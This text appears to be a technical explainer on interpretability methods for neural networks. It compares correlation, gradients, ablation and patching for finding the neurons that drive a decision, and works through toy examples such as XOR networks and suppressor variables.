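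*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* states the general case, which explains the large weight. Let $s$ be the signal and $\rho$ the noise, with

$$x_1=a_1s+d_1\rho,\qquad x_2=d_2\rho.$$

The noise cancels only if the weight on $x_2$ is $-d_1/d_2$ times the weight on $x_1$. A suppressor that responds only weakly to the noise therefore needs a large outgoing weight. Gradient times the activation's deviation from its mean can detect such a neuron, but the engineer has to average the absolute values because the signed values average to zero.

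An ablation test can miss neurons that the network uses if other neurons do the same job. Suppose a network classifies an image as "1" because two neurons each subtract 0.5 from the lead of "7" over "1", which leaves the lead at −1. Ablating either neuron changes the lead to −0.5, so the answer is still "1". If the engineer instead patches one neuron with its activation from an image of a "7", where it adds 1 to the lead, the lead becomes −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the answer changes to "7". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that groups of two or more components exist in which patching any one flips the answer but ablating any one does not. Without further assumptions, neither test's result constrains the other's.

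Training can encourage duplicates. *Dropout*, for example, randomly silences some units at each training step, so storing the same information in several places can keep it available. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained networks with dropout on random labels. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share silenced in training, and then accuracy fell quickly.

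A common cause can also produce a misleading correlation. Suppose most of the sevens in a dataset come from people with slanted handwriting. A neuron that responds to slant will correlate with the answer "7", even if the network uses it only to tell "4" from "9". This neuron drives some decisions, so the engineer has to record which answers change when they ablate it. Adding upright sevens and slanted images of other digits would weaken the correlation.

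### Selective neurons and overall loss

In an early, influential study, Morcos and colleagues tested whether neurons that favour one class are important. They zeroed units one at a time in three image classifiers and compared the increase in test loss with each unit's class selectivity. The rank correlation was only 0.095 on MNIST, but it was −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so the more selective units there tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, they found no sign that more selective units mattered more. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

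Depth may explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity was higher in later layers, while ablation did more damage in early ones, so combining the layers would produce a negative correlation even if there were none within any single layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, they found no relationship in the later ones, and most of the negative correlation came from the early layers.

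Overall loss also understates the importance of selective neurons. If ablating a neuron raises the loss on "7" by 0.5 and leaves the other nine digits unchanged, the average loss rises by only about 0.05. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each class and found that a few units dominated the accuracy on particular classes.

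*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) later found a similar result by ablating 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz in an audio model. This affected particular classes more clearly than ablating random neurons did. Accuracy on country and pop improved, possibly because the model had relied too much on these neurons.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows that averaging over all prompts can hide a feature's effect on one answer. It tests learned features of GPT-2 that each respond to one person's name. Ablating one feature lowered the correct name's lead by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating the top 15 together lowered the average lead over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.33. Class selectivity is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's overall importance, but it may still help find neurons that matter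 for one answer.

### Information the network doesn't use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether neurons that encode a grammatical property also affect the model's use of it. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, treating the 768 coordinates of its internal vectors as neurons, and compared three rankings:

- *Linear* uses the weights of a linear classifier, as Dalvi and colleagues did.
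- *Gaussian* adds one neuron at a time, choosing the one that most improves a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations.
- *Probeless* uses the difference between a neuron's average activations for different labels. For a yes/no property, this is the point-biserial correlation without the adjustment for the neuron's spread.

Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking and compared it with a random one. The Gaussian ranking was best at picking small sets of neurons for a classifier to predict the property from. But when they changed the neurons inside BERT, the Probeless ranking usually had the largest effect, and Gaussian generally did worse than Linear. So the neurons from which a property is easiest to read are not necessarily the ones the model uses.

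Zero ablation was of little use in this experiment. In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. They had more success with *translation*, which moves each selected neuron toward its average for another label:

$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+\alpha_j\left(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\right).$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s average for the current label $z$, and $z'$ is the new label. The step size $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons made the model produce the right word in the wrong form 37% of the time, while ablating them never did.

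This comparison favours Probeless because translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference in averages that Probeless uses to rank neurons. A step of eight times that difference can also push activations far outside their normal range. The experiment shows that the model responds to large changes in these neurons, but it gives weaker evidence that the model relies on them in ordinary sentences.

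A similar gap appears in a newer study of language models that call external tools unnecessarily. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that steering the neurons with the largest classifier weights did no better than the controls. Steering neurons chosen by their contribution to the output worked much better. In the Qwen models, it removed 79 to 100% of the unnecessary calls, while steering the same number of random neurons in each layer had little effect.

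A strongly active component can even inhibit the answer it correlates with. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that the most prominent features for a class in the late layers of a vision transformer tended to inhibit that class.

But even if an ablation doesn't change the output, the network may still use the information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that match opening and closing brackets. A classifier could read the nesting depth from the activations, but the models could match brackets without the directions that encoded it. Interventions inside the attention calculation showed that those directions still helped determine which earlier bracket the model attended to.

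### Which activations carry the effect

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the few images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect those images account for. They zeroed each filter of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and measured the effect on accuracy and loss for every image in the ImageNet validation set. They then sorted the images by the filter's average activation and added up the absolute effects from the top:

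| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about eight times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. The absolute values include small, random effects, which may exaggerate the share of the less active images. Even so, a label based on the top images can miss part of a neuron's role. For example, one neuron in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

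Correlation over a full dataset includes these lower activations, but it gives the neuron only one number. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes intervening on a neuron only when its activation is within $\tau$ standard deviations of its average for a concept. With an average of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\tau=1$, the intervention would apply only to activations between 1.5 and 2.5. If the neuron's activations for dogs and snow fall in different ranges, the engineer can test each role separately.

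### Two hundred neurons and a secret rule

A challenge set by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, shows how the choice of replacement value can affect the result. Casper trained a network to sort MNIST images into two classes according to a secret rule. Contestants had to work out the rule from the network, the images and a hint, which was one picture of a "1". The network followed the rule on 95.58% of the test images.

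The winning team found that the network compared each image with the "1" in the hint and with its negative, in which light and dark are swapped. Images that closely resembled either one belonged to class 1, and those in between belonged to class 0. A simple formula based on this similarity agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

The team sorted the 200 neurons in one layer into 48 that detected the "1", 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing. Correlation would have understated the importance of both groups of detectors, because each group is off for the class 1 images that the other group detects. About 17,000 of the 60,000 images were in class 1 because they resembled the "1", and about 14,000 because they resembled the negative. If each detector were on for its own kind of image and off for the rest, the correlation with the label would be only 0.61 for detectors of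 the "1" and 0.53 for detectors of the negative.

The team first tried zero ablation, expecting a detector to be zero when its pattern was absent. But the detectors for the negative rested below zero, so setting them to zero made the network classify almost every image as class 1. Suppose the group contributes −2 to the lead of class 1 when at rest, and everything else contributes +1. The lead is −1, so the network outputs class 0. Zeroing the group raises the lead to +1 and changes the output to class 1, even though the group had detected nothing.

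Replacing each activation with the neuron's lowest value in the dataset worked much better. For images closer to the "1", ablating the "1" detectors reduced performance to chance, while ablating the other detectors made almost no difference. For images closer to the negative, the effects were reversed.

The team then used *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with values from other images wherever the proposed explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. They gave the 121 inactive neurons values from any random image. A group of detectors that should have been silent got values from another image on which it should also have been silent, and a group that should have been active got values from an image with a similar score. With all these replacements made at once, 93 to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, as long as the scores differed by no more than about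 1%.

Always answering "class 1" would match only about half of the labels, so this is strong evidence for the explanation. The result supports the three groups as a whole, but doesn't show that the network needs each of the 48 "1" detectors. A useful control would be to sort the neurons randomly into groups of the same sizes and repeat the test.

The replacement value doesn't always matter this much. For neuron circuits in language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.80. It takes little time to plot a neuron's activations before ablating it, and doing so would have revealed the problem with the MNIST detectors.

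### Changing one neuron and fitting a line

Correlation can measure a causal effect if the engineer sets the activations instead of only recording them. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) did this in seven language models, using prompts such as one asking for the capital of Japan. They shifted one neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to 10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct word. The input stayed the same, so any change in the probability came from the shift.

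They then fitted a straight line through the origin. With $\delta_i$ for each shift and $\Delta p_i$ for the resulting change in probability, the slope is

$$\text{NEG}=\frac{\sum_i\delta_i\,\Delta p_i}{\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

Suppose shifting the neuron's activation by −2, −1, 1 and 2 changes the probability by −2.1, −1.0, 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points. The sum of the products and the sum of the squared shifts are both 10, so their ratio, the *neuron empirical gradient*, is 1 percentage point per unit of activation.

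Zhao and colleagues called a neuron linear if the correlation between shift and change was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. By this standard, 92 to 97% of randomly chosen neurons were linear in six of the models, and 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The relationship weakened with larger shifts but remained strong for shifts of up to 10.

A correlation near 1 here means the line fits well, not that it is steep. Most single neurons in a large model have a tiny effect, and any smooth function looks nearly linear over a small enough range. To compare neurons, the engineer should multiply each neuron's slope by how much its activation normally varies. The slope also differs between prompts, and the experiments cover only factual questions with one-word answers.

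Measuring the slope for each neuron takes 100 runs per prompt, so Zhao and colleagues tried to estimate it from ordinary gradients. The sizes of the ordinary gradients and the measured slopes had an average correlation of 0.96, but their signs often disagreed. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the sign of the activation largely fixed this. The corrected estimate took 0.16 seconds to calculate for a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model, compared with 19 seconds for integrated gradients. Its correlation with the measured slopes ranged from 0.59 in a Qwen model to nearly 1 in BERT.

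This correction is puzzling because the slope of a straight line should match the ordinary gradient in both sign and size. The reason may be that a positive shift in the experiment moved activations away from zero, making negative ones more negative. An engineer should therefore check the sign on a few neurons before relying on the shortcut.

Predictions also became less accurate when several neurons changed together. But even with 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was at least 0.7 in both models tested.

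### A practical order of work

An engineer can start by ranking all neurons twice, once by correlation and once by gradient times activation difference, and taking the top 50 or so from each list. Both rankings matter because correlation misses suppressors and the gradient can be zero for a neuron that affects the decision.

The next step is to ablate the candidates one at a time on new inputs and record the change for each answer separately, using a difference between scores. The engineer should repeat the measurement on random neurons from the same layers, because without this control a large effect may only show that the network is sensitive to damage in that layer.

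The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence from the comparison can be. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses five random draws. With five groups, candidates that are no different from random neurons will still beat all the controls one time in six, and with twenty groups, one time in 21. Lowering this probability to 1% takes 99 groups, which is practical for a small network.

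*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) used random groups of neurons, matched for size and layer, as controls in a study of how audio-language models decide whether a speaker has a cognitive impairment. In the four strongest cases, ablating a selected 0.5% of the MLP neurons raised or lowered the odds of that decision by a factor of about 5 to 13. Ablating the random groups changed the odds by a factor of no more than about 1.2 on average. The researchers also compared their strongest groups with equally active neurons, since removing any very active neuron may do more damage.

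To rule out other explanations, *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) ablates neurons with unusually large weights as a control, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) ablates neurons that don't distinguish between the meanings under study. The engineer should also test an unrelated task, because some neurons are necessary for almost everything the model does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for individual language tasks in six models. Performance fell by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% in other areas.

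Finally, the engineer should ablate neurons in groups, including candidates that had no effect on their own. Neurons with closely correlated activations are likely duplicates, so it makes sense to ablate them together. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups neurons in image classifiers by the image patches that activate them, and allows a neuron with several roles to belong to more than one group. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing the shared direction from all the activations at once if the duplicates are spread too widely to list. In its language model, ablating single units had almost no effect on predictions, which the paper attributes to redundancy.

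For a small group of neurons, the engineer can test every combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for groups of seven to nine neurons involved in behaviours such as adding a plural "-s". Nine neurons have 512 subsets, so testing them all on 100 prompts takes 51,200 runs. Twenty neurons would have more than a million subsets. The paper uses only prompts on which the whole group had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, so an engineer should also report how often the group fails those tests.

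If ablating a group changes the answer, the group is necessary on those inputs, but its role may still be unclear. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes a further test for attention heads that would also work for neurons. The engineer copies the group's activations into a run on a prompt that requires a different calculation, then checks whether the answer shifts toward the original calculation more than with matched controls.

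## Why first-layer neurons are hard to read this way

Gradients and correlations tend to pick worse candidates for ablation in the first layer than in later ones, even though it is often easy to see what a first-layer neuron responds to. In the small digit classifier, each first-layer neuron has a weight for every pixel, so an engineer can arrange its 784 weights as a picture and see which pixels raise or lower its activation. In some language models, an engineer can run every token in the vocabulary through the first MLP layer and list a neuron's activation for each. This is possible in the Pythia models because, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, that layer receives information only about the current token.

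But neither the picture nor the list shows how the neuron's activation affects the output. A neuron that detects a horizontal bar may raise the score for "7" through one second-layer neuron and lower it through another. Training records don't reliably show this effect either. In ResNet-20, changes to the first layer during training raised the loss overall, even though all the network's information about the image passes through that layer.

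### A network with two neurons

The *exclusive-or* function gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two first-layer neurons can compute it:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

The first neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and the second is active only when both inputs are 1. Subtracting twice the second neuron's activation turns a count of 2 into the correct answer, 0.

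| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | $y$ with $h_1$ set to 0 | $y$ with $h_2$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Over the four inputs, $h_1$ deviates from its average by −1, 0, 0 and 1, and $y$ deviates from its average by −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The products are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which add up to 0, so $h_1$ has no correlation with the output. For $h_2$, the products add up to −0.5 and the correlation is −0.58.

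A ranking by correlation would therefore put $h_1$ last. But setting $h_1$ to zero gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and −2. If the network answers "yes" whenever $y$ is above 0.5, it now never answers "yes", and two of its four answers are wrong. Setting $h_2$ to zero makes only one answer wrong.

Correlation misses $h_1$ because the output first rises and then falls as $h_1$ increases. Mutual information would detect it, since $h_1$ shares 1 bit with the output, compared with 0.31 bits for $h_2$.

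Gradients also work well here. On every input, the gradient of $y$ is 1 with respect to $h_1$ and −2 with respect to $h_2$. Across the four inputs, gradient times activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for $h_1$, and 0, 0, 0 and −2 for $h_2$. These values equal what ablating each neuron removes from the output, because $y$ is a linear function of $h_1$ and $h_2$. In this small network, the first layer is also the last one before the output.

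### Adding a second layer

Suppose the network has to decide whether an odd number of three inputs are 1. It can keep $h_1$ and $h_2$, add a first-layer neuron $h_3$ that copies $x_3$, and repeat the same trick one layer later:

$$u=h_1-2h_2+h_3,\qquad k_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(u),\qquad k_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(u-1),\qquad y=k_1-2k_2.$$

Now every value of $h_1$ occurs equally often with a "yes" and a "no", because changing $x_3$ always reverses the answer. The same is true of $h_2$, and of $h_3$ because changing $x_1$ also always reverses the answer. All three first-layer neurons therefore have a correlation of 0 and a mutual information of 0 bits with the answer, and no statistic that compares just one of them with the answer over all eight inputs can find it. But setting $h_1$ to zero makes five of the eight answers wrong.

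The gradient is no longer constant either. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, the gradient at $h_1$ is +1 if $x_3$ is 0 and −1 if $x_3$ is 1, so it averages to zero over those four inputs. (This takes ReLU's slope at zero as 0, as PyTorch does.) Gradient times activation is no longer exact. When all three inputs are 1, it predicts that ablating $h_1$ will lower the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1, because $k_1$ reaches zero when $h_1$ has been reduced by half.

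### Gradients that cross many layers

The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron is a sum over the paths between them, so it usually has the most terms for a first-layer neuron. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) shows that in a ReLU network, a path drops out of this sum if any later neuron on it is off. With five hidden layers of 100 neurons, 100 million paths lead from each first-layer neuron to a given output. If a small change in the image switches off one second-layer neuron, a million of those paths can drop out.

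As a result, gradients at similar inputs can differ greatly. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proved how quickly the agreement falls in a network with random starting weights. They assumed that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the layer's neurons active in common. Half of the neurons active for one input are then active for the other, so a path through $L$ layers that is open for one input has a chance of only $1/2^L$ of being open for the other. Only these shared paths make the two gradients agree, since different paths have unrelated random weights. The correlation between the gradients is therefore

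$$R=\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

This is 0.5 for a neuron one layer from the output and about 0.001 for a neuron ten layers away. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in a 24-layer network that took a single number as input, the gradients at neighbouring points looked like white noise.

Under these assumptions, gradients on single images are no smaller in early layers than in late ones, but their averages over many images are. Suppose we average the signed gradients over 100 images, and the gradient on each image has a typical size of 1. For late neurons, whose gradients have a correlation of 0.5 between images, the average has a typical size of 0.71. For early neurons, with a correlation of 0.001, it is only 0.10. In a ranking of the whole network by average gradient, late neurons would therefore score about seven times higher than early ones, even if both had equally large effects on each image. Balduzzi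 and colleagues measured a decline of this kind with networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10.

Skip connections, which bypass layers, reduce the problem considerably. With these and batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt L$ with depth $L$. For a 100-layer network, the predicted correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's contribution is scaled to a tenth. Transformers also have skip connections, so their gradients probably shatter less than those of a plain network of the same depth.

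The theorem applies only at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect less shattering afterwards. It therefore does not quantify shattering in trained networks, which are the ones engineers usually want to explain. However, the two-layer example shows that a gradient can also change sign between similar inputs in a trained network.

Satkiewicz argues that trained networks have clearer gradients than they appear to. ReLU gives a barely active neuron the same slope as a strongly active one. He softens ReLU's abrupt change in slope, only in the backward pass, so that weakly active neurons count for less. In three standard image classifiers, the modified gradients looked much more like the relevant objects. He calls part of his theory speculative, and resemblance to an object doesn't show that a first-layer neuron drives the decision. An engineer could test that by checking whether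 the modified gradients predict the effects of ablation better than ordinary gradients do.

Even an accurate gradient may poorly predict the effect of a large change such as ablation, for example if a later layer has saturated. Most of the curvature that Zhang and Wang measured arises after the neuron, so the errors should be largest in the first layer, which has the most layers after it.

Gradient estimates are not always less accurate in early layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with actual patching in two models that control robots. In one, π0.5, the estimates for most types of change were reasonably good in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. For another type, attribution patching estimated the largest positive effect of all, while actual patching showed a negative effect. These results are for whole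 layers, so errors for single neurons may have cancelled out. Even so, the results are a good reason to measure the error at each depth with a few real interventions before discarding early-layer scores.

### Features that many decisions share

Correlation has a different problem with early neurons, which often detect something that many decisions use. Suppose a neuron in the digit classifier fires on every "1", "4", "7" and "9" and no other digit. If the ten digits are equally common, its correlation with "7" is only 0.41, although ablating it might affect every "7". A later neuron that fires only on sevens would have a correlation of 1, even if it merely combined signals from neurons like the first one.

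In a language model, the shared feature may be a word. A neuron that fires for "bank" in both "river bank" and "financial bank" may be responding to the word itself, but standard measures would count it as superposition because it seems to represent two unrelated things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* finds that most neurons shared between two meanings respond to the form of the word, and only a small remainder reflects superposition. Neurons that ignored the meaning were 6 percentage points worse at telling the meanings apart than those that distinguished them. Such neurons can be essential for recognizing the word but correlate poorly with an answer that depends on its meaning.

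### Three neurons for "social security"

Early layers also seem to contain real superposition. Gurnee and colleagues trained *sparse probes*, linear classifiers that can use only a few neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word when it is paired with a different one.

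Many neurons seemed to pick out a single phrase almost perfectly. On a much larger sample of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many different, unrelated phrases. Three neurons from one layer all responded to "social security", but each responded even more strongly to some other phrases. These other phrases mostly differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text.

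A first-layer neuron can help to recognize a phrase but correlate only weakly with it. In a simplified example, three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security" and on nine other phrases, with no overlap between the three lists of nine, and 0 on everything else. If all the phrases are equally common and rare, each neuron has a correlation of about 0.32 with "social security". A neuron in the next layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$ has a correlation of 1 because it fires only when all three early neurons are active, which happens only on "social security".

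Gurnee and colleagues suggest that phrases are well suited to sharing neurons (superposition) because only one phrase can end at a given word, so two never occur there at once. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers have unusually large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, which they expect from superposition.

A negative constant alone does not show that a neuron is in superposition. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with one layer of neurons to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. The neurons that responded to a single feature had negative constants, while those that responded to many had positive ones. Unlike phrases, the features in their experiment varied in strength and could occur together, so this result and the earlier one may both be right.

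The sparse-probe evidence also has limits. A feature that needs three neurons may be a combination of three simpler features, such as "living", "female" and "soccer player", which would not require superposition. Pythia's first MLP layer receives only the current token, so it cannot detect multi-token phrases, and the evidence for compound words begins in the second layer.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to a single broad property, such as whether a text is in French. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, and barely changed the loss on other text. Single-neuron rankings are more likely to work for neurons like these.

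Training may also affect how hard the first layer is to read. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy models, different learning rates produced very different numbers of single-feature neurons with the same loss. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron of their own and five had two. Adding neurons also produced more single-feature ones but required more computation. These results come only from small networks with artificial data, but they suggest that unreadable neurons aren't always necessary for good performance.

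### Early neurons in the SERI MATS experiment

The SERI MATS experiment, which traced updates to training text, offers a small comparison between layers. The researchers set the weights of flagged neurons to zero and counted how many different tokens were involved in the predictions that changed. They also recorded what share of those tokens the training record had flagged for that neuron:

| Part of the MLP block | Different tokens affected, average | Flagged in advance |
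|---|---|---|
| First layer, first matrix | 179 | 1.7% |
| First layer, second matrix | 260.5 | 2.3% |
| Third layer, first matrix | 192.25 | 3.5% |
| Third layer, second matrix | 35.1 | 13.7% |

Ablating one first-layer neuron affected 330 tokens, many of them only once. Only eight of these had been flagged in advance, and seven were digits, strings of zeros or a symbol. The researchers found no clear connection to the training text for any neuron in the first or second layer. They suggest that early neurons may build features for later layers to use, which would explain why ablating one affects so many tokens.

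The comparison is weak, though. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* lists only three first-layer neurons, so the figure of 179 comes from one neuron and the figure of 260.5 from two. The "neurons" of the first matrix are also probably coordinates of the incoming vector, so the two second-matrix figures, which differ by a factor of seven, are the fairer comparison.

Some of that difference could come from the test itself. Each neuron had its own set of test passages, and neurons with more passages had more chances to affect different tokens. Zeroing an early neuron also gives every later layer an unusual input, so some of the changed predictions may come from general damage to the network.

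### More information, but less of it in each neuron

A low correlation in the first layer does not mean that the layer has little information about the answer. If each layer receives only the activations of the previous one, no later layer can have more information about the answer than the first. Later layers can only keep, discard or rearrange what they receive. In the three-input network, they rearrange it:

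| | Information in the whole layer | Most information in one neuron | Strongest correlation, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Second layer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.58 |
| Output | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

The input fully determines the answer, but no single neuron carries any information about the answer until the second layer, and none varies linearly with it until the output. Ablating a first-layer neuron changes most of the answers, yet an engineer who compared layers by their most informative neuron would conclude that the network first computes the answer in the second layer.

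Language models can show a similar progression. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studies a model whose units are designed to be easy to read. Even in this model, a concept that doesn't correspond to particular words in the middle layers can be decoded as words only in the final layers.

### Looking for where the correlation rises

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they look for the cells responsible for a decision. In *How to find decision makers in neural circuits?* (2004), Koulakov, Rinberg and Tsigankov proposed looking for the place where correlation with the decision rises, rather than choosing the cells that correlate most strongly with it. When a person types, for example, the activity of the finger muscles correlates perfectly with the choice of words but doesn't determine it.

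Their simplest model is a chain of units. Each unit passes on the value it receives and adds some random noise of its own, and the last unit decides "yes" if the total is positive. If only one unit is noisy and there is no input, that unit's noise determines the decision. Units before it have no mutual information with the decision, and those after it have one bit. The contribution of unit $i$ is the increase from the previous unit,

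$$D_i=F(I_i)-F(I_{i-1}),$$

where $I_i$ is the unit's mutual information with the decision and $F$ is a nearly straight function that makes equally noisy units count equally.

In a chain of eleven equally noisy units, each unit contributes the same amount to the final total. But the correlation between a unit's activity and that total rises from 0.30 for the first unit to 1 for the last, because each unit's activity includes the contributions of all the units before it. The same reasoning applies to a network's layers, which is a good reason not to compare raw correlations between them.

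Applying the formula to a trained network is harder. The formula needs noise inside the network, but an ordinary network in evaluation mode always gives the same output for the same input. Koulakov and colleagues also point out that when the input signal is much stronger than the noise, all the units correlate almost perfectly with the decision, so there is no rise in correlation to find. The formula works for chains and simple trees, but in a typical network each neuron receives input from many others. In the three-input network, the first-layer neurons would get no credit because each has zero mutual information with the answer.

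Their alternative definition works for any pattern of connections. It multiplies the variance of a unit's noise by the square of its *gain*, the amount by which the rest of the circuit amplifies that noise on the way to the output. A unit with two equally strong routes to the output has twice the gain of a unit with one such route, so it contributes four times as much for the same noise variance. Under this definition, an early neuron can score high even if it correlates weakly with the decision.

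An engineer can score a neuron by adding a little random noise to it and measuring how much the output varies. When the noise is small, the output's variance is close to the squared gradient times the variance of the noise, so this method is a form of gradient tracking and has the same weaknesses. In the two-neuron network, equal noise gives $h_2$ four times the score of $h_1$, although ablating $h_1$ makes more answers wrong.

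### Correlating within subsets of inputs

Splitting the inputs into groups can reveal when a neuron's relation to the answer changes direction. In the exclusive-or network, $h_1$ has a correlation of 1 with the output when $x_1$ is 0, and −1 when $x_1$ is 1. These correlations cancel when the engineer combines the two groups.

The split makes $h_1$ easy to find, but the sign of its correlation with the output can still be misleading. Raising $h_1$ while holding $h_2$ fixed increases the output on every input. When $x_1$ is 1, the correlation is negative only because $h_2$ rises along with $h_1$ and lowers the output by more than $h_1$ raises it. An engineer should therefore use the subsets to find candidate neurons, then intervene on them to determine the direction of their effect.

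The engineer may also not know how to split the data. In the three-input network, $h_1$ shows no correlation until two inputs are fixed. Twenty yes/no properties form 190 pairs, and each pair divides the data into four subsets, so the engineer would have to check 760 subsets for every neuron. Each subset would contain only about a quarter of the data, and many of the highest correlations would arise by chance. Choosing a few subsets in advance is more practical, for example images of two digits that the network often confuses.

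### Testing several neurons together

A linear classifier that uses both $h_1$ and $h_2$ can reproduce the exclusive-or output exactly, with weights of 1 and −2. Fitting this classifier identifies $h_1$, even though $h_1$ alone has zero correlation with the output. Sparse probing extends this method to larger networks by searching for small groups of neurons that predict the answer well.

A layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs and 490 billion groups of three, so Gurnee and colleagues first select the neurons whose average activations differ most between the two labels. That works for neurons like the three for "social security", each of which is more active on the phrase than elsewhere. But it would discard $h_1$, whose average is 1 for both answers. To look for such neurons, an engineer can add some candidates with high gradient scores before fitting the classifier.

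Even the best linear classifier fails on the first layer of the three-input network. Each neuron has zero correlation with the answer, so every weighted sum of them does too. A nonlinear classifier could learn the answer from the three activations, but it might do so by doing the calculation that the network's later layers do.

### Following the paths to later layers

The most direct approach is to look at how a first-layer neuron affects the next layer, then follow the effect onward. An engineer can score a single connection with the same gradient times activation difference that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses for whole components. If $a_j$ is the early neuron's activation, $a'_j$ its replacement, $w_{kj}$ the weight to a later neuron $k$, and $z_k$ that neuron's weighted sum, the estimated effect on the output $s$ is

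$$e_{j\to k}=(a'_j-a_j)\,w_{kj}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_k}.$$

In the three-input network with inputs 0, 1 and 1, setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1 through $k_1$ and raises it by 2 through $k_2$. Tracking the routes separately shows these opposing effects, whereas the total change of +1 would suggest that $h_1$ only works against a "yes". Both estimates are exact in this case.

A route can still go unnoticed when the later neuron's gradient is near zero, although integrated gradients reduce this problem. There can also be far too many routes to examine. For example, the circuit for subject–verb agreement has about 100,000 connections.

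It therefore makes sense to start from a later neuron that ablation has already shown to drive the decision, and use its weighted sum in place of the output score. If that neuron is in the second layer of a plain network, the gradient of its weighted sum with respect to each first-layer neuron is the weight connecting the two, which is the same for every input and so cannot shatter. Ranking the first-layer neurons by this weight times their typical change in activation gives a short list of candidates.

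This list leaves out any first-layer neuron that affects the decision by another route. To check for such routes, the engineer can ablate a first-layer neuron while holding the later neuron at its original activation. If the decision still changes, the later neuron does not account for the whole effect.
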